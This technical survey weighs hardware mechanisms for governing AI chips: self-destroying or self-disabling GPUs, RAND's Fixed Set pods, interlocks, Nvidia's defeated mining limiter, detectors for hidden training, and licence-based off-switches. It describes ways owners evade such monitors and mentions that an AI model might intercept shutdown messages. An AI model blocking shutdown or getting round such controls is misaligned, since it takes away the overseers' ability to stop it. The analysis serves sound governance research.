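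Nanothermite, a reactive material applied to the chip as a thin coating, releases intense heat when an electrical pulse sets it off. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* reports a laboratory test in which an add-on module irreversibly destroyed one silicon chip in less than 10 milliseconds. The module doesn't require a specially designed chip, so retrofitting looks possible. However, it is intended for a memory chip, and a GPU is larger and sits under a cooler built to carry heat away. The coating would also be in the path of the GPU's normal cooling. Because nanothermite is reactive, it may share some of the permit and transport problems of detonators.

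The workshop report mentions other possible methods, including releasing acid onto the silicon and heating a material that expands and shatters the chip. These look less promising for a product than the electrical methods.

### What happens when the power is off

All three methods and the sensors need stored energy, which usually comes from a battery. Batteries have drawbacks that IBM's customers already know about.

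Team Group's drive has no battery. According to Taiwan Excellence, a Taiwanese product award, it resumes an interrupted destruction when power returns. This doesn't fully protect secrets, because a thief can remove the memory chips and read them without powering up the drive. But a GPU can't compute without power, so disabling it can wait until someone switches it on, provided that the chip can detect that it has been opened and that the intruder can't remove the disabling circuit first. A key-generating enclosure could make the opening detectable, since its measurements would be wrong at the next start. One-time cells inside the chip could largely prevent removal of the circuit. Nobody seems to have built this combination, but it might remove the need for a battery.

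A commercial product now does something similar without destroying anything. In November 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips, which are for AI outside data centres (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). According to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026), AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors to the back of the main one, and the chip will not boot if anyone tampers with that piece or removes it. The intended customers include defence, critical infrastructure and financial companies.

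This is a real AI chip that stops working after a physical attack, which makes it closer to the offline GPU than anything in Sencan's tests. However, the protection works by preventing the chip from starting, and it has the same weakness as the lockout on IBM's cards. The chip is also much smaller than a data-centre accelerator, and the protection has to be built in at the factory.

There appear to have been no GPU tests since Sencan's. Tom's Hardware's *TeamGroup shows off external SSD with wireless ‘self-destruct’ function* (2026) describes a portable successor to Team Group's drive that erases itself and then burns out its hardware when the owner sends it a text message. It has to be on a mobile network to receive the message, so a thief can keep the drive intact by blocking the signal.

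### When erasing the keys is enough

How much damage the device needs to do depends on what its designer wants to prevent. According to Petrie and Aarne, a device meant to keep data secret should erase the data and the keys, while one meant to stop someone from later using the accelerator in forbidden ways should permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can switch off the safeguards.

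Zeroization provides nearly all the protection for secrets, as it does in IBM's cards. Sencan argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee, because an attacker with enough time can image a chip, copy its design and extract what is stored on it. This argument is reasonable for anything the chip can't erase, such as a secret built into its wiring, but less convincing for the design. Someone who wants to copy a chip can usually buy an unprotected one of the same model and take it apart, unless every unit of that model carries the same protection.

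Erasure leaves one danger, that the owner keeps trusting hardware an intruder has altered. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any that stop. An offline GPU can't send this signal over a network, so its owner would need a local display or a visiting inspector.

Preventing later use of a GPU is harder than erasing its data. The workshop report suggests deleting the key a GPU needs to boot, but this is still zeroization and leaves the circuits intact. Team Group's drive has a gentler mode that wipes the data and leaves the drive reusable. That may be fine for a stolen drive full of secrets, but it would defeat the purpose for an offline GPU, because the opponent is usually the owner, who put the data there and probably has a copy. The owner would lose almost nothing if the data were erased, but would have to pay for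 a new chip if the old one were destroyed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats destruction as optional for this reason. In its design, tampering always erases the secrets, and the buyer or regulator can choose whether it also blows a large number of microscopic fuses.

The chip doesn't have to be reduced to dust, because nobody can train a model on a large fragment, though a spy might learn something from one. For an offline GPU, it is enough that repairing the chip costs more than buying another and doesn't get much cheaper after the first success. Overvoltage might meet that standard in a retrofitted product, and one-time cells could probably meet it in a new chip. Detonators would also meet it if they worked every time, but they would add a risk of injury for very little extra benefit.

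## The Fixed Set proposal: chips that connect only to approved chips

A GPU has no direct way to detect whether it is online, because its traffic doesn't show where the host got the data or where it will send the results. Fixed Set, a 2024 proposal from the US research organisation RAND, avoids this problem by restricting which other chips an accelerator can communicate with, a limit that hardware can check.

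### What a sensor detects in each position

Suppose a server has one GPU, and its host has a network card connected to the internet. A remote customer sends a question, the host passes it to the GPU, and the GPU returns an answer. The GPU would receive the same data if someone typed the question on a keyboard attached to the server. In both cases the data arrives over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its plug-in cards.

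The amount of data reveals little either. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a GPU running a large language model produces at most roughly 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At about two bytes per token, that is 20 kilobytes per second on a connection that can carry 128 gigabytes per second.

Moving the sensor away from the chip helps, but every position has blind spots.

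| Sensor position | What it detects in this example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Data passing between the GPU and the host | The network card and its cable |
| On the GPU's board | Anything plugged into the board itself | The network card, which is in the host |
| At the tray boundary | The cable and the traffic on it | A radio inside the tray, and whatever is at the far end of the cable |
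| In the room | The cable, nearby machines and perhaps radio signals | Parts hidden inside a closed case, and a drive in someone's pocket |

Part of the on-chip sensor already exists. Ansari, citing RAND's report, notes that Nvidia's H100 has counters for traffic on PCIe and on NVLink, the faster connection between Nvidia accelerators. The counters measure how much data moves but don't record where it goes. Ansari also considers them weak against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were built for debugging.

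The host is only slightly better able than the GPU to detect a network connection. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the workshop report, a host can detect its own network interfaces but may have no information about the wider network. Network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices. If the cable in the example ran to a second computer, and only that computer were online, the host might not detect the outside connection.

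A sensor can also miss traffic if it is too far from the chips. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap (a device that copies the traffic on a cable) can miss traffic that stays at lower levels of the network. For example, a tap on a building's internet connection would miss data sent between two trays in the same room.

For an offline GPU, the tray boundary looks like the best position. The rule there can be "no data cable", so it doesn't matter what is at the other end. But somebody has to check the inside of the tray before sealing it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a data-centre monitoring design that the company hasn't yet built, requires at least one internal inspection of each GPU machine to look for undeclared network parts, particularly wireless ones.

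The sensor also has to be fast. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a software monitor for a small cluster that takes a reading every 15 seconds. It covers PCIe and the main network card, but not other network cards or the management network. At the network's full speed of 100 gigabits per second, someone could copy a 70-gigabyte model in under six seconds, between two readings. An offline GPU would be safer with a sensor that reacts to the cable itself rather than to traffic.

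### What Fixed Set restricts

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed Fixed Set in RAND's report on enforcing AI chip rules through hardware. Its purpose is to stop unauthorised buyers from combining large numbers of chips into a supercomputer for training advanced AI, while leaving the chips useful for smaller jobs.

The workshop report, which Kulp co-wrote, describes chips that come assembled in a pod, each authorised in advance to connect only to the others in its pod. The chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside. A hardware *root of trust*, a protected part of the chip that the rest of the system relies on for security, would protect the connections and help detect tampering.

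The workshop report describes an identity check for the "adjustable cap", a looser version of the idea in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic ID, and before two chips exchange data, each verifies the other's ID with public-key cryptography. The chip being checked proves its identity with a private key that it never reveals, and the other chip verifies the proof with the matching public key. Fixed Set would presumably need a similar check against a list that doesn't change.

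Limiting the outside connection hinders training because training needs far more communication than running a finished model. When many machines train one model, they have to share their computed corrections, called gradients, at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If a machine sends one set and receives another every ten seconds, it needs about 270 gigabytes per second. A 72-GPU machine that only answers questions needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less.

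They also tested the difference on four Nvidia A100 GPUs in two machines:

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training designed to communicate less (DiLoCo) | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |

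In a small test, a limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from other workloads, except that loading a model onto the machines also exceeded it. The DiLoCo training method cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to detect. Better methods might stay under the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call their version trivially easy to fake, because the monitor is software running on the owner's machines.

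A chip with a bandwidth limit that prevents training is still online. At 1 megabyte per second, someone could copy out a 70-gigabyte model in about 19 hours. Lucid Computing recommends a higher limit, 1 gigabit per second for a pod of 72 GPUs, which would allow the same model to be copied out in under ten minutes. Using an analysis it generated with AI, the company estimates that its design would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times less efficient. But neither limit would do much to keep a model secret, and a pod under either could serve customers over the internet all day.

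Fixed Set has a trigger very close to the offline GPU's, in that a forbidden connection disables the hardware. The workshop report says that chips should test for unauthorised changes, such as someone connecting additional chips to the pod, and be disabled if they find any. However, the forbidden connection is to another chip, not to a network, and the report doesn't specify whether the chips could be restored afterwards.

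The proposal has several weaknesses:

- Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a pod with a permanent membership list can't accept a replacement. The workshop report leaves open whether anyone could update the list securely.
- Data can still reach chips outside the pod through the host's processor, though more slowly. The workshop report suggests deliberately adding delay to PCIe to discourage this.
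- A few compromised devices might be enough to link pods that are supposed to be separate. An attacker would then not have to defeat the protection on every chip.

US export rules have already had trouble with limits on connection speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials relied too heavily on such limits, because manufacturers could understate a chip's speed or sell chips whose speed could be changed after the sale. A chip that enforced its own limit would avoid the first problem, and also the second if nobody could change the setting.

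### The interlock

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing Fixed Set in parallel with flexHEG, the sealed accelerator with a separate monitoring processor, and possibly making it part of flexHEG later. Petrie and Aarne describe a component, the *interlock*, that could enforce the connection limits. It sits on the accelerator's main data path, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can read, block or encrypt this traffic, and it doesn't depend on the accelerator reporting its own activity accurately.

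The interlock could be part of the chip, a small separate chip beside it, part of its memory, or a relay further away. The closer the interlock is to the processor, the faster it has to be, since an H100 exchanges data with its memory more than 20 times as fast as it does over PCIe.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to add an interlock to existing machines. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers who share a server. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

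A modified network card wouldn't suit an offline GPU, because the machine shouldn't have a network card at all, and an owner could cheat by installing an ordinary one. The interlock would have to be between the GPU and its host. Ansari notes that the published literature hasn't yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if a separate processor handled all its traffic.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence from network taps, which removes the need for chips that both sides trust. This suits a data centre where inspectors can install and guard the taps, but a GPU sold to a private buyer would need built-in protection.

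### How the devices identify one another

Petrie and Aarne describe a seven-step procedure, *encrypted cluster formation*, for setting up a group of accelerators that can communicate only with approved members:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique ID for each device.
2. The monitoring processor in each device lists the devices to which it has to send data.
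3. It obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which decides whether to approve the connections, or look them up in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its private key, and can also check that the sender is approved.
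7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

After that, a device outside the group can copy the traffic but can't read it. It also can't insert its own data, because the encryption method, AES-GCM, adds to each message a code that only a device with the key can produce.

The stored table is the version that would work offline. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia already supports something similar for checking its devices' identities behind an air gap. A manufacturer's table would normally list every genuine device, but Fixed Set needs one that lists only the members of a pod. To replace a broken chip, someone would have to change that table. Petrie and Aarne propose that flexHEG devices accept an update only if enough members of a specified group have signed it. A technician could presumably carry such an update to an offline pod by hand, which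 might solve the replacement problem.

AI chips often send the same data to many others, so in this procedure each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore gets the keys of every device that sends to it, and can read their transmissions or impersonate them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent. This would make impersonation harder but wouldn't prevent eavesdropping.

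Identifying a peer doesn't establish where it is or what else it is connected to, which is the larger problem for an offline GPU. Encryption works equally well over the internet, so an approved chip could be on another continent. A time limit on replies would restrict how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that proves its identity within 10 microseconds can be at most 1 kilometre away. But it could still be next to a machine that is online.

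The host is the hardest case because it has to supply questions and receive answers in readable form, and it can then send those answers anywhere. Approving a host therefore also means trusting its connections, unless the host is in the same sealed tray as the GPU and the tray has no network ports.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the interlock could delay all outside data by a few seconds, to stop people from secretly combining separate groups of accelerators for training. This wouldn't require the device to identify anything. Someone asking a model questions could tolerate the delay, but machines trying to train a model together would slow down considerably. The delayed data would have to be stored. Three seconds of data is 384 gigabytes on a full PCIe connection but only 3 megabytes at 1 megabyte per second, so the delay would work well with a speed limit. The delay would not stop someone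 from copying a model out.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic takes 75 operations per byte, which would use about 3% of an H100's computing power. About 50 of the 75 operations are for encryption, and the rest are for the authentication code.

A GPU that works alone has no NVLink traffic, so it needs to encrypt only its PCIe connection. Petrie and Aarne give 0.5% for this, but their printed calculation uses the memory rate of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11%. The PCIe rate they give elsewhere, 128 gigabytes per second, does produce 0.5%, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

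Even 0.5% may be an overestimate, since the H100 already has a dedicated circuit that encrypts PCIe traffic. That circuit adds some delay, and the workshop report says NVLink would probably need a similar one.

Counting operations can be misleading, however, because moving the data may be harder than encrypting it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of hardware that records a cluster's traffic for inspectors, using the same kind of authentication code. On an Nvidia network processor built for 400 gigabits per second, the dedicated circuit reached only about 162, because each piece of data had to move into and out of memory. Nvidia claims the full 400 for data that the circuit processes as it passes through. An interlock would therefore work best if it encrypted data in transit, without storing it first. NVLink on an H100 carries 18 times as much data as that 400-gigabit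 connection, so a multi-accelerator version would be much harder to build than a single-GPU one.

### Blocking a connection or destroying the chip

There is a good case against destroying a chip that can block every unapproved peer. The data never leaves, so the design avoids the tradeoff between reacting too early and reacting too late. A technician who plugs in the wrong cable finds that it doesn't work and unplugs it. A false trigger temporarily interrupts the owner's connection but doesn't destroy an accelerator. Blocking also removes an easy form of sabotage. If attaching another chip disabled a pod, anyone with a spare chip and a few minutes' access could ruin the whole pod. Petrie and Aarne list the ability to enforce rules "nondestructively" among the goals of flexHEG.

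The case for destroying a chip instead of blocking its connection is that blocking lets a dishonest owner make unlimited attempts without losing the chip. Rohlf (2024), in a critique of RAND's report and a similar one, argues that a determined adversary will find any flaw in such a mechanism, so defeating it must be extremely costly, and the cost must rise with every additional chip. Destruction can impose that cost. If an attack works one time in fifty (an invented figure) and every failure destroys the chip, the attacker loses 49 chips on average for each one unlocked. If a failure just blocks the connection, the attacker loses only time. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) makes it a basic requirement that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and leave the device working.

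Rohlf's and the memo's arguments are about attempts to defeat the mechanism, while most of the benefits of blocking apply to ordinary connections. A device could block unapproved connections and disable itself only when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne's design works roughly this way when it has to guarantee an accelerator's future use. For a new chip with an interlock, this looks better than destroying the chip because someone plugged in a cable.

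The best remaining argument for destroying a chip because of a connection applies to existing hardware. An interlock has to handle all the accelerator's traffic at full speed. A sensor that only detects a cable in a port can be much simpler, because no data passes through it, and someone could add it to a tray already in use. But the sensor can't block data, so it can only shut the GPU down, temporarily or permanently. A temporary shutdown barely deters an owner who can restart the GPU at will. Permanent disablement would deter the owner, but so would a lock that only an outside party could release, or permission that expires, and neither of those would destroy a working chip because of a technician's mistake.

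## Nvidia's mining limiter: a GPU that slowed itself on detecting a forbidden use

In February 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it detected that its owner was mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. By mid-2022, mining software had restored full speed on most models with the limiter. The limiter responded to mining rather than to a network connection, and it slowed cards but never disabled them. Still, it may be the largest test so far of GPUs that restrict themselves when their owners do something forbidden, because Nvidia sold the cards to the general public and many buyers could make money by defeating the limiter.

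### Why Nvidia added it

In cryptocurrency mining, computers race to guess a number that, when run through a formula called a hash function, gives a result that fits the currency's rules. The winner receives new coins. GPUs were good at mining Ethereum, and when its price soared, miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a mining limiter for one new model, the GeForce RTX 3060, and a separate line of mining cards without display outputs.

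Nvidia's stated aim was to get cards to gamers, but it also had commercial reasons for the limiter. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, an article on the hardware site AnandTech, Smith (2021) notes that the mining cards fetched higher prices. Gaming cards that never went to miners also couldn't flood the second-hand market if mining collapsed, as it had in 2018. The limiter could serve these purposes even if it was breakable, as long as it made the card a worse investment for miners than the alternatives.

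### What it looked for

The card's driver, the software on the owner's computer that operates the card, looked for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Nvidia published few details, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, explains that this was fairly easy because Ethereum mining, unlike games and most other computing, consists almost entirely of reading scattered locations in memory as fast as the memory allows. Smith adds that the limiter also checked for circumstantial signs, such as a card with no monitor or with an unusually narrow connection to the computer. Both signs are common among miners, who often attach many cards to one cheap computer, but a scientist's card may have no monitor either.

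Nvidia's limiter inferred a forbidden activity from its effects on the hardware. Detecting a cable with a sensor at the edge of a sealed tray would be easier, because the sensor would only have to register whether the cable was there. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a proposal for chips that need a licence to run, similarly describes its design as probably simpler than Nvidia's limiter because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

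The driver, the card's firmware and the chip were meant to check one another. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the three that would prevent owners from removing the limiter. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the handshake relied on digital signatures. The card accepted only firmware and drivers that Nvidia had signed, so it would reject an altered driver. But a signature shows only who made a driver, not that the driver is free of mistakes or that nobody can fool its test for mining.

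### How it failed

| Date | Event | Ethereum speed, as a share of the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the complete limiter | Up to 100%, on Windows |
| Mid-May 2021 | New RTX 3060s start to require a corrected driver | About 50% |
| Late May 2021 | Nvidia adds the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards | About 50% |
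| August 2021 | Mining software partly defeats the limiter | 68–70% |
| Spring 2022 | Mining software fully defeats it on most models | 100% |
| Later in 2022 | Mining software partly defeats the newest version | 90% |

Nvidia caused the first failure itself. Less than a month after the launch, it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter. A company spokesman told TechRadar (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*) that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that Nvidia had removed it. In a test reported in Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, one card computed just under 22 million hashes per second (MH/s) with the old driver and just under 42 with the new one.

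Removing the driver from Nvidia's site didn't help much, because copies were already in circulation. The driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, so card owners could keep using it indefinitely. Smith points out that the damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

The remedy applied only to new cards. Smith guesses that Nvidia blew one or two microscopic fuses in each new chip so that it would reject older firmware, while the newer firmware rejected older drivers. Petrie and colleagues would use similar write-once bits to disable a chip, but these fuses only prevented a return to old software. When Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models, it had sellers label them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the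 Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would keep their full speed.

In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards to 68–70% of their full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). The RTX 3060 Ti mined at about 60 MH/s before Nvidia introduced the limiter, 30 with it, and 41 with the new software, as reported in RedShark News' *miners bypass nvidia lite hash rate limiters*.

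Even after miners had partly broken the limiter, it still made the card a poor purchase for them. At 41 MH/s, the card would take nearly 290 days to earn back its price, against 248 days for a competing AMD card, according to Klotz in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*. At the same prices, it would have taken about 400 days with the limiter intact and about 200 with no limiter.

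That ended in spring 2022, when the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could unlock the full speed of nearly every LHR model. The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed this independently, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reports that an RTX 3080 reached almost 100 MH/s. Only the RTX 3050 and one version of the 3080, which had a newer limiter, could not be fully unlocked. NiceHash later recovered 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

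A mistake like Nvidia's in March 2021 would be harder to correct on an offline GPU, because the maker couldn't send it a fix over a network. Giving each driver an expiry date would limit the damage, but the machine would need a clock that its owner can't reset, and an honest owner who missed an update would have a GPU that doesn't run.

### If every failed attempt had cost a card

Owners could try to bypass the limiter as often as they liked. Mining software displays the hash rate, so they could tell almost immediately whether an attempt had worked, and they lost only time if it failed. If an attempt took one minute (an invented figure), an owner could make 1,440 attempts a day on a single card. If every failure had destroyed a $329 RTX 3060, those attempts would have cost about $474,000.

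More generally, suppose that each attempt works with probability p and that each failure destroys a card worth c. The expected loss before the first success is:

c × (1 − p) / p

The attack is profitable if this cost is less than N × g, where N is the number of cards it will unlock and g is the gain from each. Klotz's figures imply a price of about $940 for an RTX 3060 Ti. If one attempt in a thousand works, the attacker should expect to lose about $940,000 worth of cards. A miner with ten cards would have no reason to try it. But the extra 11 MH/s from NBMiner's partial unlock was worth about 87 cents a day per card. Across 20,000 cards (another invented figure), that would repay the loss in under two months.

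The deterrent is therefore strong against someone who owns a few chips, but much weaker against someone who finds a bypass that works on every chip. It would be strong against both only if each chip required its own bypass.

Destruction also doesn't prevent breaks that require no experiments. Nobody had to risk a card to benefit from Nvidia's faulty driver, and attackers can often learn a good deal by studying a driver without running it.

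A harsher penalty can give miners more reason to hide. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), which detects mining using activity counters built into processors, notes that miners could disguise their work but would lose speed and profit. Under Nvidia's limiter, a disguise that slowed mining by more than half was pointless, because undisguised mining still ran at half speed. If detection destroys the card, a disguise that slows mining by 70% may be worth using.

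Disguises for AI training fall on both sides of that line. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested four of them on a range of models and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

### The cost of misjudging lawful work

Smith had not seen the RTX 3060's limiter react to anything except mining. This is encouraging, but one reviewer's experience is weak evidence about rare cases, and a user whose unusual program ran at half speed might never have found out why. If the limiter had destroyed cards instead of slowing them, its mistakes would have been obvious and expensive. A single faulty driver that wrongly classified a popular game as mining could have ruined many cards in a day.

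AI work is harder to classify than Ethereum mining. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses nine of the GPU's readings, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and improving the detector in response.

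| Round | Disguised training caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining, for disguises not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the detector works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Each range covers several disguises. Once a disguise was in the training data, the detector caught it every time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, which seems fair for a data centre where someone keeps the detector up to date. An offline GPU with a fixed detector would get results more like those in the middle column. Its maker could improve the next batch, as Nvidia did in May 2021, but chips already sold would keep the old detector.

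These results also assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an owner who controls the machine can forge readings or replay old ones. They instead used a current probe around the GPU's power cable, and distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In an offline GPU, the probe could go inside the secure enclosure, out of the owner's reach.

Another approach is to train the detector only on permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current during permitted work and built a monitor that flags anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That suggests nearly three false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to give a precise rate. Such a rate might be tolerable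 if each alarm only prompted someone to check, but not if it destroyed the GPU.

The monitor also needs recordings of everything the GPU is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. With a permanent penalty, the chip would have destroyed itself because it was idle. A university with such a GPU would run a similar risk each time a researcher tried a new kind of simulation. If a dishonest owner can tamper with the recordings, the monitor may also miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

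In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) prefer slowing a chip to shutting it down when the evidence is this uncertain. They simulated an Nvidia A100 with adjustable limits on its memory system. Cutting one of the chip's fast internal memories to an eighth of its size made a language model up to 80% slower at reading a prompt but barely affected how fast it wrote the answer. Adding delay to the same memory mainly slowed the writing instead. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. No one seems to have built these controls into a real GPU, but they would be more selective than Nvidia's limiter and just as easy to undo after a mistake.

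Slowing a GPU is effective against mining and training because lost speed costs the owner money. It does little to prevent use of a forbidden network connection, because the host can still use the connection at full speed.

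## Embedded off-switches: chips that stop unless permission is renewed

A chip doesn't have to detect forbidden activity if it stops by default. In September 2025 James Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG reports, proposed AI chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the design, which is a dead-man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. It has no connection sensor, and a chip with valid permission would work just as well online. But the chip stops when permission isn't renewed, rather than when a connection is detected, which removes the offline GPU's worst weakness.

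### How a security block works

The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and goes through these steps independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes on to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
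3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

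The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. It has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a repeat is practically impossible. The chip holds only the public key, so taking it apart reveals nothing that would help someone sign a licence.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, while the random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie puts the total per block at under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari considers this allowance tight, because extra protection against an owner with laboratory equipment would take more transistors. That may be right, but the chip has room for more, since blocks three times the size would still use only 1.5% of its transistors.

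To unlock the whole chip, an attacker would have to defeat nearly every block without damaging the logic next to it. If each attempt had a 99.9% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks would be about 1 in 22,000. This assumes the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all the blocks shared a design flaw, an attacker could use it to defeat them together, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none.

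Having so many blocks is also a risk for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would have at least one failed block. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use but expects manufacturers to manage the risk as they do for the many other standard circuits in a chip.

A reply to the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* describes a very similar design, with "toll units" that block signals inside the GPU until someone pays the manufacturer. Its writer sensibly proposes building the units into the GPU itself, because an owner could bypass a separate chip by imitating its approval signal.

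### Stopping when a signal is absent

Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The offline GPU instead keeps running until it is connected to a network. Similarly, a message from a trusted monitor triggers the kill switch in Forzani's thesis.

| Device | Signal | Signal present | Signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|
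| Embedded off-switch | A new licence | Runs | Stops when the allowance reaches zero |
| Offline GPU | A detected connection | Stops permanently | Runs |
| Forzani's kill switch | A shutdown message | Stops or slows down | Runs |

Blocking the licences only stops the owner's own chip, but hiding a connection from the offline GPU's sensor lets the owner keep using the GPU while it is connected. Ma and Forzani recognise the same problem with shutdown messages, which a person or an AI model might intercept or block.

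The off-switch's signal is also much harder to fake. Forging a licence requires the private key, while plugging in a cable is enough to trigger an offline GPU. According to the forum post on anti-tampering, if GPUs destroy themselves when they overheat, an attacker can sabotage the air conditioning, and the owner may abandon the protection after replacing the hardware a few times.

A broken connection sensor leaves the GPU running, while a broken licensing system stops it. A designer could make the sensor send a continuous "no connection" message, so that cutting its wire would stop the GPU. But a sensor that failed to detect a connection would keep sending that message, and the GPU would keep running.

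### Licences carried in by hand

Hand-carried licences address the 2023 objection about air-gapped machines because the chip can check them without a network. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore a broken communication link, and suggests physically transporting storage devices in an emergency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also describes licences that chips verify offline and owners renew by physical delivery.

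The labour needed to deliver licences by hand depends on how long each licence lasts. In an example with invented figures, each delivery takes four hours, including security checks, and 1% of deliveries arrive too late.

| Licence lasts | Deliveries per year | Hours of work per year | Chance of at least one stoppage in a year | Longest the chip runs after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 1,460 | 97% | 1 day |
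| 1 week | 52 | 208 | 41% | 1 week |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 4% | 3 months |

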